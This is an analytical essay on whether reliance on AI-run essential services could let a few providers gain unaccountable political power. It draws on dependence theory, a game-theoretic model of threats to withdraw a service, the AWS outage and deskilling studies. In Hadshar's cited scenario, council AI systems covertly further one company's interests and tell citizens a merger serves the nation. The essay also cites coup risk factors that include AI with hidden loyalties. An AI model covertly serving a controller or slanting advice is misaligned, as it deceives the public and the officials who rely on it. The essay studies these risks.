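# How AI-enabled dependence on essential services could underpin unaccountable political power

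## The claim, and what each part of it means

People depend on services that others supply, such as electricity, card payments, telephone networks and hospitals. Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work which used to need human judgement, to run these services. Companies also sell AI as a service in its own right, renting out systems that write computer code, look for weaknesses in computer networks and, more recently, send emails and buy things for customers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable of these systems.

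Some researchers and commentators fear a political consequence. If most people, or their government, came to need AI-run services that a few hands control, those hands might gain power over public decisions that nobody could take away or correct. The claim is easier to assess in parts. It has five premises:

1. AI-run services become essential to most people or to government.
2. Few people or bodies control those services, and substitutes are slow to arrange.
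3. A controller can withdraw the service or ration it.
4. This ability brings the controller concessions from officials or support from the public.
5. Elections, courts and legislatures fail to correct the result.

The conclusion, as stated, needs all five premises. For example, a town may have only one water company, which nobody could replace within a year and which could shut off the water. The company still gains little political power from this if a regulator sets its prices and the law forbids it to disconnect people for their politics. A long chain of premises is also less likely to hold than it seems. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

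Those odds are invented, and in practice the premises affect one another, because a controller that wins concessions can use them to weaken the bodies that might correct it. *From Economic to Political Power* (Khomyanin and Prüfer, 2026) presents a formal model with this feature. In the model, a government that tolerates a firm's harmful activities erodes its own democratic institutions, which makes it more tolerant still, and countries of middling democratic quality decline fastest.

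### Power, essential services and accountability

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow their idea of power from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. They define power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Weber's definition centres on resistance, while theirs also covers an actor who gets its way because nobody objects, such as a controller whose users are pleased with it. Under either definition, power comes in degrees. A firm that can delay one regulation has some, and a firm that can choose the minister has much more.

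An essential service is one whose loss would quickly do serious harm to most of those who use it. Power supply, payments, medical care and communications are essential in this sense, but film streaming is not. A service may be essential even when the software it uses is not. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to draw up its staff rotas. Medical care is essential, but if ward managers can go back to a spreadsheet the next morning, whoever controls the AI system has no power over the hospital. The provider is the organisation that supplies a service. The controller is the person or body that can decide who gets it and on what terms, and may be the provider, its owner, an official or a foreign government.

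Accountability is a duty to answer for decisions to others who can penalize the decision-maker or remove them from power. A company that publishes yearly reports on its conduct is not accountable if nobody can fine, sue or replace it. A controller whom nobody can overrule has unaccountable power even if they mean well.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, reaches a similar list by examining human rights in the European Union. He sees the greatest risk where a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists. Opacity is not a separate premise among the five, but it affects whether institutions can correct decisions, because voters and judges struggle to overturn a decision whose grounds they cannot see. Marciniak reviews existing studies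 without attempting to measure the overall effect on rights, and he distinguishes a risk to a right from a proven violation.

Stead and Hobbs use the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Dependence enters their account at two points. First, an actor that controls AI infrastructure on which governments and industries rely may dictate terms and resist regulation. Later, a society that has lost its alternatives to AI may be unable to undo the arrangement. Power can be unaccountable without being nearly this extreme. For example, a firm that gets one inquiry dropped by threatening to switch off a ministry's software, and suffers no consequences, has escaped accountability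 on that matter, even though the rest of democratic life continues.

### Pressure on officials and support from the public

A controller might turn a service into political power by pressuring officials or by winning over the population. Pressure works when officials fear losing a service the government cannot do without. They learn that the service may stop or get worse, and they give in because a cutoff would hurt them more than it would hurt the controller. A dozen people can settle the matter, and the public may never hear of it. In an earlier version of their paper, Khomyanin and Prüfer (2025) used the 2024 conflict between the businessman Elon Musk and Brazil's Supreme Court as their case. They single out digital markets as a source of vulnerability because firms there can withdraw services at short notice.

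Public support needs many more people and is harder to hide. Users vote, speak or act for whoever controls a service they rely on, out of gratitude, self-interest or fear of losing it. Officials who want to restrain the controller then face opposition from those users. This may happen without any threat to withdraw the service, as long as users know who provides it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a mild form of it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI development if they later want to. One obstacle is that the visible losses from restraint will grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, and people who value AI companions or medical advances may oppose restraint. He considers this obstacle difficult to reverse and the political influence of AI companies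 reversible, and thinks each makes the other worse. These are his judgements, not measurements, and he allows that job losses or malicious uses of AI could lead the public to support restraint.

The controller's identity matters as much as the route, because different controllers answer to different people. A company answers to its owners and any regulators with authority over it. A domestic executive, such as a president who can give orders to the provider, answers at least formally to the voters who depend on the service. A foreign state does not answer to the people it could cut off.

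Recent examples of government control come from the United States. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government told the AI developer Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its models or be either designated a supply-chain risk or compelled under an emergency procurement law. In June the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Control that day lay with a foreign state for a business in an allied country, and with the domestic executive for an American using the same model. Woodward and Rogoyski still describe the danger to national security as prospective, since most successful computer intrusions exploit basic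 security failings.

### Coups, surveillance and persuasion

Several other accounts of AI and political power don't require anyone to depend on a service. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis by the research group Forethought, gives three risk factors for a seizure of power: a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to capabilities such as weapons design and hacking. A general with obedient drones could take a capital whose inhabitants had never used an AI service. Mass surveillance and mass persuasion also work on people who don't depend on whoever is using them.

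One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the power would survive if every user could move to an equally good rival tomorrow. Power that came from dependence would disappear, but the general would still have his drones and the secret police their cameras. The argument that automation could free rulers from needing their people's labour and taxes is different again, because it is about people losing influence over the state, which need not give anyone new power over them. Real cases may well combine these. A service that everyone uses also gathers data about everyone, and an assistant that people rely on for news can slant it.

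The mixture is easy to see in an invented scenario from *Extreme power concentration*, a piece by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The table sets out the scenario and marks what each step relies on.

| Year | What happens | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex AI, an American company, automates AI research. Its competitors do the same within months. | A lead in capability |
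| After 2029 | Washington puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council. Apex secures three of the nine seats and provides the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. | The government's dependence on one provider, under official secrecy |
| By 2032 | AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. Only people with connections to the council or the main companies can use the best AI tools. | Dependence and rationing |
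| By 2032 | The president proposes to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, which would put 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI in one company. The council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal dies. | Persuasion, made stronger by the economy's dependence on AI |
| By 2032 | The council's AI systems quietly further Apex's interests. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it serves the nation. | Secrecy and persuasion |
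| By 2035 | The council's project decides which countries receive AI assistance. | Foreign states' dependence |
| By 2035 | The two companies' systems draft most proposals and filter the news and government briefings. | Secrecy and persuasion |

Nobody in this story cuts off a service or threatens to. Dependence gives Apex influence over the council's daily work in proportion to its seats, and it makes the forecast of collapse frightening, but the president loses because he can't check the advice he gets. With honest advisers he might have blocked the merger, however much the government relied on Apex's software. The scenario is therefore a much better example of narrow control of a necessary service than of leverage gained by withdrawing one. Hadshar herself calls it very stylised.

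### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

80,000 Hours names three routes to extreme concentration of power: power grabs, economic forces that let some actors bypass institutions, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. Dependence on services is not one of the three. It calls the economic route "quite speculative" and reports that the experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most. It also says power might stay spread out, because AI may be less capable than expected, commercial competition may give everyone access to good models, or ordinary regulation may be enough.

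In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power. She also described a future close to the public-support route. In it, elections continue, nobody has a job, the candidate who offers the most generous state handouts wins, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

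Writers on technology policy tend to describe this as already happening. *Infrastructural Capture* (2025), from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, argues that the US federal government now operates through infrastructure provided by large technology firms, and that this dependency already gives the firms leverage over later policy and procurement. An opinion article in the American magazine The Nation goes further, arguing that the firms are too embedded to be allowed to fail and know they can use this to dictate policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) more tentatively suggests that taking part in society might come to require AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations.

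These writers describe different amounts of power. Influence over the next round of government contracts is a familiar kind of corporate power, whereas Hadshar accepts that the concentration of power she fears would be far more extreme than any in the past. Evidence of the familiar kind of power partly supports the claim that dependence produces leverage, but it does not show that the leverage would grow without limit or that institutions could not remove it.

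### How far AI services have spread

The available figures cover purchasing and supply, and show use only indirectly. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, puts Microsoft's contracts at over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times the value of those held by Palantir, the next largest supplier. Local officials told the researchers that they had almost no alternatives. Stead and Hobbs report that, worldwide, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity, and Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Marciniak points out that a customer may have several AI models to choose from that all run on the same company's machines, which such figures can conceal.

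In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) observes that people and organisations can switch between AI models fairly easily. He expects personal agents to be much harder to leave, because an agent learns its user's preferences and works through the user's bank, calendar and email accounts. Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. His argument is a forecast, and at least six large firms still compete in the market.

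A person or institution depends on a service when they need it and have no adequate substitute available in time. Contract values and market shares don't measure this, and use on this scale does not by itself amount to dependence. A council may have paid for an AI tool that drafts letters its clerks could write themselves, and a shopper whose AI agent stops working can still visit the shop.

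## When using a service becomes depending on it

### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) described how one party's need becomes another party's power. He treated power as a property of a relation between two parties, and objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. A bank may have a good deal of power over a builder who can borrow nowhere else, and none over a builder who has savings.

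Emerson calls the parties A and B, and either may be a person or a group. B depends on A when A's actions help B get something B wants. The dependence rises with how much B wants it and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. An alternative that is harder or more expensive to use reduces the dependence less, so a lender in a distant city makes a builder less independent of his current lender than one across the street would. Emerson did not say exactly how desire and availability combine, because he thought only observation could settle that.

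He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. Since dependence usually runs both ways, each relation has two equations:

- Power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

A's advantage is the difference between the two. Power in this sense is a potential and may go unnoticed for years, until A asks for something B does not want to give.

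Two parties that depend on each other equally still have power over each other. In early 2025, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, each had considerable power over the other, though perhaps not equally. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology firms, OpenAI was spending more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services, and Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

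Emerson thought that unequal relations are unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its power and the weaker one then looks for relief. His equations allow four ways of restoring balance. If A is an AI provider and B is a town council that uses its software, they are:

1. B wants the good less. The council decides it can manage without automatic summaries of its meetings.
2. B finds other sources. The council signs a contract with another provider.
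3. A comes to want more from B. The council becomes a showcase customer whose praise the provider values.
4. A loses its alternatives to B. All the councils in the country buy together, and the provider cannot afford to lose them. Emerson's own example was workers forming a union.

He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which B changes its own values until A's demands no longer hurt. For example, a council that once objected to storing its records abroad may decide that it doesn't mind, but it is still as dependent as before and just as vulnerable to further demands.

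### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, protest or campaign, which he called voice. Exit requires an available alternative, and the availability of alternatives is also part of Emerson's definition of dependence.

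Electricity customers can sometimes switch providers. For many years, Lubbock, Texas, had two competing electric utilities. Knowledge Problem's *Exit, Voice, and Lp&l* recounts that an unhappy customer could switch with a phone call and a wait of about three days, and that by most accounts rates stayed low and service was good. Households in Lubbock needed electricity as much as households elsewhere, but neither utility had much power over any one of them because they could easily switch.

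Losing customers does not always push a provider to improve. An essay on Hirschman in the Washington Monthly describes his idea of a "lazy monopoly", which may be glad to lose its most troublesome critics. His reasoning also applied to schools, since private schools can draw away the parents who would have pushed hardest for better public ones. Something similar could happen with AI. The customers with the most technical skill may be able to leave and run their own systems, but that is poor evidence that everyone else can. If they do leave, the remaining customers lose the people most likely to notice a fault and complain about it.

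### Four tests of dependence

Emerson and Hirschman together suggest four questions to ask about any service:

1. **Harm.** How much would users lose if the service stopped, and how soon?
2. **Substitutes.** How good is the best thing they could turn to at once?
3. **Switching time.** How long would a full replacement take?
4. **Selective withdrawal.** Can the controller cut off chosen people, places or institutions while others keep the service?

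The harm test corresponds to how much B wants the good. The tests of substitutes and switching time both measure availability, but they are separate because an excellent replacement that takes a year to install is little use to a hospital that can wait only a day. Emerson assumed that A could give or deny B what B wanted, but selective withdrawal needs its own test because it affects whether a threat is believable. A controller that can only switch off everyone at once would lose all its revenue and anger its own supporters. If it can cut off a single newspaper or town, it loses little revenue and angers fewer supporters. It can also make speaking out dangerous, since a critic may be the next to lose the service.

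A service passes a test when the answer favours the controller. The table gives rough judgements for a typical user of five services.

| Service and user | Harm if it stops | Best substitute at once | Time to full replacement | Selective withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains electricity, for a household | Severe within days, sometimes hours | A generator or batteries, for the few who own them | Usually years, as most streets have one network | Yes, one address at a time |
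| Search engine, for a person searching | Slight | Another search engine | Seconds | Weak, as most searches need no account |
| Consumer chatbot, for a casual user | Slight | A rival chatbot | Minutes, or longer to rebuild a personal history | Yes, by closing an account |
| AI system that decides benefit claims, for the agency | Severe for claimants within weeks | Caseworkers, if the agency still has enough | Months or longer | Yes, by ending one agency's access |
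| Cloud host, for an organisation that runs everything on it | Severe within hours | None, unless the organisation keeps a working copy elsewhere | Weeks to years | Yes, by closing an account |

Mains electricity passes all four tests almost everywhere, while search engines fail most of them even though the market is extremely concentrated. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google held illegal monopolies in internet search and search advertising, but anyone who dislikes Google's results can repeat the search on a rival site.

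A small shop that finds its customers through Google depends on Google more than a person searching does. If Google removed the shop from its results, the shop could not move its customers to another search engine. It would have to reach them some other way, which might take months, while its competitors carried on as before. Google therefore has little power over the person searching but a good deal over the shop, which is consistent with Emerson's view that power is a property of relationships.

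Benefit claimants depend on the agency that pays them because nobody else will, and this was already true when clerks decided claims on paper. Automation also makes the agency depend on whoever supplies and maintains the system. A supplier that can stop the system has power over the agency. To have power over an individual claimant, the supplier must be able to change the rules or overrule a decision, which it may not be able to do.

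oiip regards this kind of dependence as new in the history of corporate power. In the early twentieth century the United Fruit Company built railways, ports and communications networks in Central America and intervened in the politics of several countries there. Oil companies later had great influence in Washington. But the US government never needed either to run its own offices, whereas it now stores records, verifies identities and coordinates supplies on private platforms. The comparison is useful, but it covers systems with very different switching times. A department might replace its video-calling software in a week and need years to move its tax records.

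### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to companies, governments and individuals. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its largest group of data centres, in northern Virginia, failed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, it lasted 15 hours and stopped or slowed thousands of sites and apps, including the messaging services Signal and Snapchat. IBTimes UK reported that banking apps were also affected. DW, the German broadcaster, called it the most significant internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which crippled systems in hospitals, banks and airports.

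The outage began when the system that directs other computers to DynamoDB, an AWS database, failed. Programs could not reach their data, and the fault spread to the service that rents out virtual computers and the one that distributes traffic among them. Organisations that had never heard of DynamoDB stopped working because one of their suppliers used it.

The outage is good evidence that the services that failed were harmed and had poor immediate substitutes. They had strong reason to move elsewhere that morning, but they mostly waited for Amazon to recover. Because the outage lasted less than a day, it doesn't show how long moving to another host would have taken. It is also no evidence about selective withdrawal, since nobody chose which services failed, and Amazon's own shopping site was among them.

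Preparation made a large difference. According to an annotated version of Amazon's report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the form of the database that keeps copies in several regions was almost unaffected, so customers who had paid for those copies could carry on. But because Amazon still held the copies, they would not have protected a customer whose account Amazon had decided to close. That customer would have needed a copy with another company or on their own machines.

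AWS promises to publish a summary of every large failure and to keep it available for at least five years. Its summary of the October failure gives the cause, but *The Pragmatic Engineer* noted that it left out why the repair took so long. The technology news site The Register blamed the departure of engineers who knew the systems thoroughly, though Amazon's summary did not confirm this. If The Register is right, even a company with Amazon's money could not quickly replace their knowledge.

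### What AI may add

Any software can be hard to replace, but AI may be harder to replace because people lose skills, the service stores their personal history, and organizations build procedures around one model and dismiss staff.

The best evidence about skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used it worked without it. They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000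 colonoscopies.

The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

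However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. Some doctors performed few examinations, and all of them used the same AI product. Even with the software on, the clinics found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Relying on the software could have made the doctors worse, or the new patients could have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain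 against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

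| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first phase and the last, although some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Smaller studies also suggest that doctors learn from working with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and reported that training with AI improved their later work.

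Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, performance would be worst in the first weeks after the AI was withdrawn and would then recover, which would favour a controller only in a short dispute. Even taken at face value, the Polish result describes doctors who became worse at a task but could still do it. A total loss of skill is more likely where new recruits never learn to work without the software, and neither study followed anyone long enough to observe that.

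Von Thun expects stored personal history to make AI agents hard to leave, but how hard is difficult to measure. A user could copy some of that history to a rival, and laws can require providers to hand it over in a usable form. For most people, losing it would be more like changing family doctor without their medical notes than like losing medical care.

Organisations build procedures around a particular model. Staff learn which instructions it follows reliably, engineers connect it to other software, and auditors approve it for certain tasks. A replacement may be just as capable but make different mistakes, so the organisation has to repeat the testing. The Pentagon, for instance, has had difficulty replacing Anthropic's model, Claude.

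A low initial price can hide these costs. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares recent agreements that give US agencies discounted AI tools with an earlier offer from Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged the government $150 million in technical services and offered a "free" security upgrade. Dudley concludes that such offers are not really free. An agency pays little to start using a discounted tool, but the cost of leaving grows as its staff rebuild their work around it.

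The loss of trained staff may be the most serious obstacle to doing without an AI system, because an agency can't replace them immediately, even with enough money. Suppose a benefits agency has 500 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a week, or 10,000 in all. It buys an AI system and keeps 50 of them for difficult cases. If the system stops, those 50 can decide 1,000 claims a week, and the backlog grows by 9,000 a week. If hiring and training replacements takes six months, about 234,000 people will be waiting by then. These numbers are invented, but an agency could come to depend in this way on a system whose work people once did well. An agency that kept 250 caseworkers would still have a backlog, but it could decide the most urgent claims first and would be much harder to threaten.

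### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some said the new model was colder, and some described losing a friend or confidant. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

These users would count as dependent under Emerson's theory, because he included emotional rewards among the things people want from one another. For someone attached to GPT-4o's manner, a more capable model was no substitute. But GPT-4o was not an essential service, since most ChatGPT users carried on with the new model. People may be furious when a café closes even though they can easily eat elsewhere. A minority may have suffered real harm, especially those who relied on the model for company, but the volume of the protest is a poor measure of how many.

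The outcome also shows that OpenAI depended on its subscribers' money, and they could cancel and go to a competitor. In Hirschman's terms, they used voice, and the possibility of exit gave the company a reason to listen. A household that complains to its only electricity network cannot threaten to leave. Users' attachment might still matter in politics if they campaigned on a company's behalf, but they would do so because they liked the service rather than because they needed it.

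### The case that customers can leave

The strongest evidence against dependence on AI models is that several companies sell models of similar quality. Many businesses buy from more than one, sending each task to whichever model does it best or most cheaply. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen steeply. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, reported a growing consensus that models were becoming commodities, which buyers choose mainly on price. Microsoft was advising customers to focus on connecting models to their own data and working methods.

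Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. A provider cannot switch off a copy that a customer already has. By most estimates, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so a customer who lost access to every closed model would fall back to roughly what the best of them offered a few months earlier. Few organisations have come to need an ability that models gained so recently. The main exceptions are in fields such as computer security, where a defender with an older model may face an attacker with a newer one.

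In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly a substitute could appear by releasing an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. AI Now concludes from this that cheap models help the companies that own data centres and the products through which people use AI. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but AI Now gives other reasons, including that cheaper AI may increase use so much that total demand for computing rises. Many observers also believed that DeepSeek had trained its model partly on the output of an OpenAI model. If so, the substitute depended partly on the company it might replace.

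Even cheap and plentiful models need machines to run on, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of those machines. Smaller hosts may also depend on large firms. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, presented itself as a remedy for the shortage of computing power. When it went public, it turned out to be heavily in debt and to depend on large technology firms such as Microsoft for almost all of its business.

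How much this concentration matters depends on how many customers need to move at once. A single ministry that lost its host could probably move to another. But if four firms each owned a quarter of the world's capacity and one cut off all its customers, the other three would each need a third more capacity to take on the work, and new data centres take years to build. A whole country therefore can't rely on rivals' spare machines as safely as a single customer can. Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so a government could keep enough machines of its own for its most important work, provided it bought them before a dispute began.

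Leaving an AI provider is also harder when it controls products that people use every day. Google has placed its Gemini model in its search results, and Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant inside the office software that many businesses already use. Users can still open another chatbot, but a company that wants a rival assistant to read its calendars, documents and emails needs either Microsoft's cooperation or new office software. If it replaces the software, switching assistants takes as long as moving the whole office to the new software. Microsoft has this advantage because of its position in office software, and would have it even if its AI model were no better than anyone else's.

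### Which AI services pass all four tests

No general-purpose chatbot passes all four tests today. Most users would suffer little if theirs stopped working, and they could switch to another within minutes. The models that businesses rent usually fail at least one of the tests too, at least where the business has tested a second model or can run an open-weight one.

An organisation depends on its cloud host if it keeps everything with that one company and has no working copy elsewhere. Many AI services run on cloud hosts and share this weakness, although a payroll program or an online shop on the same machines is just as exposed.

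The AI services most likely to create dependence are specialised systems inside organisations that can no longer do the work by hand. A benefits agency would depend on such a system if the supplier could end its access, claimants needed their money within weeks, its caseworkers had gone and a new system would take months to approve. The evidence here does not identify an agency that meets all four conditions, and one such agency would not make a whole population dependent on AI. But an agency could become this dependent through ordinary decisions to save money, and it would still need months to recover even if many good models were on the market.

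## How a provider can extract concessions from a government

Governments made concessions to firms they depended on long before AI. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business". An elected government needs private firms to invest and employ people, but it can't order them to. If they invest less, the economy weakens and voters punish the government, so officials try to keep firms content. Blokland uses this idea in *Politics is no Match for Business* to explain dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Musk's car company, Tesla, opened a factory.

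In Lindblom's account, firms rarely need to threaten anyone. Investors who expect a new tax to reduce their profits will invest less without coordinating or making demands, and officials can anticipate this. But nobody can use this power to obtain a specific decision, such as dropping a court case, because nobody can promise that investors will return in exchange. The provider of an essential service can make such an offer, since it controls the service and can stop or restart it.

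Either kind of pressure works better on a government with few alternatives. Khomyanin and Prüfer cite Castañeda's research on tax policy in Latin America, where business groups have more influence in less diversified economies.

### A model of the threat to leave

Khomyanin and Prüfer (2025), in *From Economic Power to Political Power*, asked when a provider's threat to leave would work. They analysed five games between a government and a single firm, each adding a complication to the one before. The games use three quantities:

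- **I** is the share of the population that has the service. The government builds part of it and the firm may build the rest.
- **γ** (gamma), between 0 and 1, is how far unserved citizens damage the government. If a share 1 − I goes without, the political damage is γ(1 − I). A democracy has a high γ, and a ruler who can ignore the public has a low one.
- **τ** (tau), between 0 and 1, is the firm's cost relative to the government's. If τ is 0.5, the firm can build any given amount for half of what the government would spend.

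In the paper's main example, covering a share I costs the government I² and the firm τI². Costs therefore rise faster than coverage, just as the last few remote farms are the most expensive to connect.

In Game 1 there is no firm, and the government weighs only the benefit of coverage against its cost. It maximises I − I² by serving half the population. In Game 2 the government also fears unserved voters, so it aims to serve a share (1 + γ)/2 of the population, which is more than half whenever γ is above zero.

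Game 3 introduces the firm, which signs a contract to supply part of the coverage at a regulated price equal to the cost of its last unit. The firm supplies a share 1/(1 + τ) of the planned coverage and the government supplies the rest, which minimizes the total cost. Both gain, but the government has to build its share before it knows whether the firm will deliver.

In Game 4 the firm's owner also wants to do something that causes the government some harm H, such as running a platform that helps radical politicians. The government can stop the activity by banning it. The owner cannot deter the ban by threatening to withhold the service, because the government knows the firm would still profit from delivering after a ban. Repeating the game makes no difference if both sides know which round is the last. The threat would be empty in that round, so it would also be empty in the round before,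 and so on back to the first.

Game 5 has no known last round, and the firm can now gain by carrying out its threat. If it delivered after a ban, the government would conclude that it was bluffing, ban the activity for good and build the whole service itself. A firm that withdraws loses one round's profit but remains believable. The government then tolerates the activity as long as the harm is no greater than what it would lose by the withdrawal:

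H ≤ (1 + γ)² / 2(1 + τ)²

Khomyanin and Prüfer call the right-hand side the firm's economic power, which sets an upper limit on its political power.

The introduction to the August 2025 version of the paper states that the firm never wins its concession in a one-off game or one with a fixed number of rounds. The January 2026 introduction omits this and describes a threat of withdrawal as enough to make a government vulnerable. But the mathematics has not changed. The owner still gives up in the one-off game, and the conclusion still requires repeated dealings. In the model, therefore, a provider with a single contract that neither side expects to renew has no leverage, however essential its service is.

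### A worked example

Suppose γ is 0.6 and τ is 0.5. The government plans to serve 80% of the population. The firm agrees to supply two thirds of that, or about 53% of the population, and the government builds the service for the other 27%. The table gives the government's position in one round, before counting any harm from the owner's political activity.

| | Firm delivers | Firm withdraws |
|---|---|---|
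| Population served | 80% | about 27% |
| Benefit from coverage | 0.800 | 0.267 |
| Government's building costs | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Payment to the firm | 0.284 | 0 |
| Political damage | 0.120 | 0.440 |
| Net result for the government | 0.324 | −0.244 |

The difference between the two net results is about 0.57, so the government will put up with any political activity that does less harm than that per round. (In an appendix to the January version, Khomyanin and Prüfer give half this amount, but the formula in their main text matches the payoffs.)

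The firm earns 0.142 a round from the contract. Suppose the political activity is worth a further 0.25 to its owner. If the firm delivers after a ban, it earns 0.142 once and nothing afterwards. If it withdraws, it gives up the 0.142 now but can expect 0.392 in every later round. It will carry out the threat if it values the next round at least 27% as much as the present one, as most businesses do.

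Much of the government's loss comes from having no time to plan. With time, it would serve the same 80% on its own, at greater expense, for a net result of 0.04. Its loss from the firm leaving for good would then be only 0.284 a round, half the loss from a sudden withdrawal.

This matters because Khomyanin and Prüfer assume that after a ban the firm withdraws for only one round. Both sides then return to their arrangement and the government tolerates the activity again, so a ban gives it one round of relief from the harm. A government that broke with the firm permanently would suffer one bad round and then be free of the harm. If it valued each round at 90% of the one before, it would tolerate harm only up to about 0.31. Khomyanin and Prüfer claim that a permanent break would make a ban even less attractive, but by their own payoffs this is true only when the harm is below 0.284. The time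 a government takes to replace the provider can therefore matter as much as the severity of the first outage.

The example shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. For instance, the government keeps its 80% target even after the firm makes coverage cheaper, although on these figures it would do better to serve everyone.

### Why elections can strengthen the firm's position

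The harm a government will tolerate rises with γ. When τ is 0.5, a government tolerates harm of up to 0.22 if γ is 0 and up to 0.89, four times as much, if γ is 1. Accountability to voters normally restrains officials, but here it gives the firm something to threaten them with. An elected minister may lose her seat if a province goes without internet access for a month, whereas a dictator could allow such an outage.

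The effect is less certain than the formula suggests. A government with a higher γ also buys more from the firm, so the firm would lose more profit by leaving, and its threat to leave is slightly harder to believe. In the example, the threat is credible only if the firm values the next round at least 15% as much as the present one when γ is 0, and at least 32% as much when γ is 1. A patient firm would still carry out the threat.

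A more serious doubt is whether people who lose the service will blame the government, as the model assumes. They might blame the firm instead, particularly if it cut them off to protect an unpopular billionaire's website. A minister who could say that the company was punishing the public because she had enforced the law might even gain votes. The baseline games also treat H as the same for every government, but voters who can punish a minister for an outage can also punish her for tolerating the harm.

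### How tolerance can erode democracy

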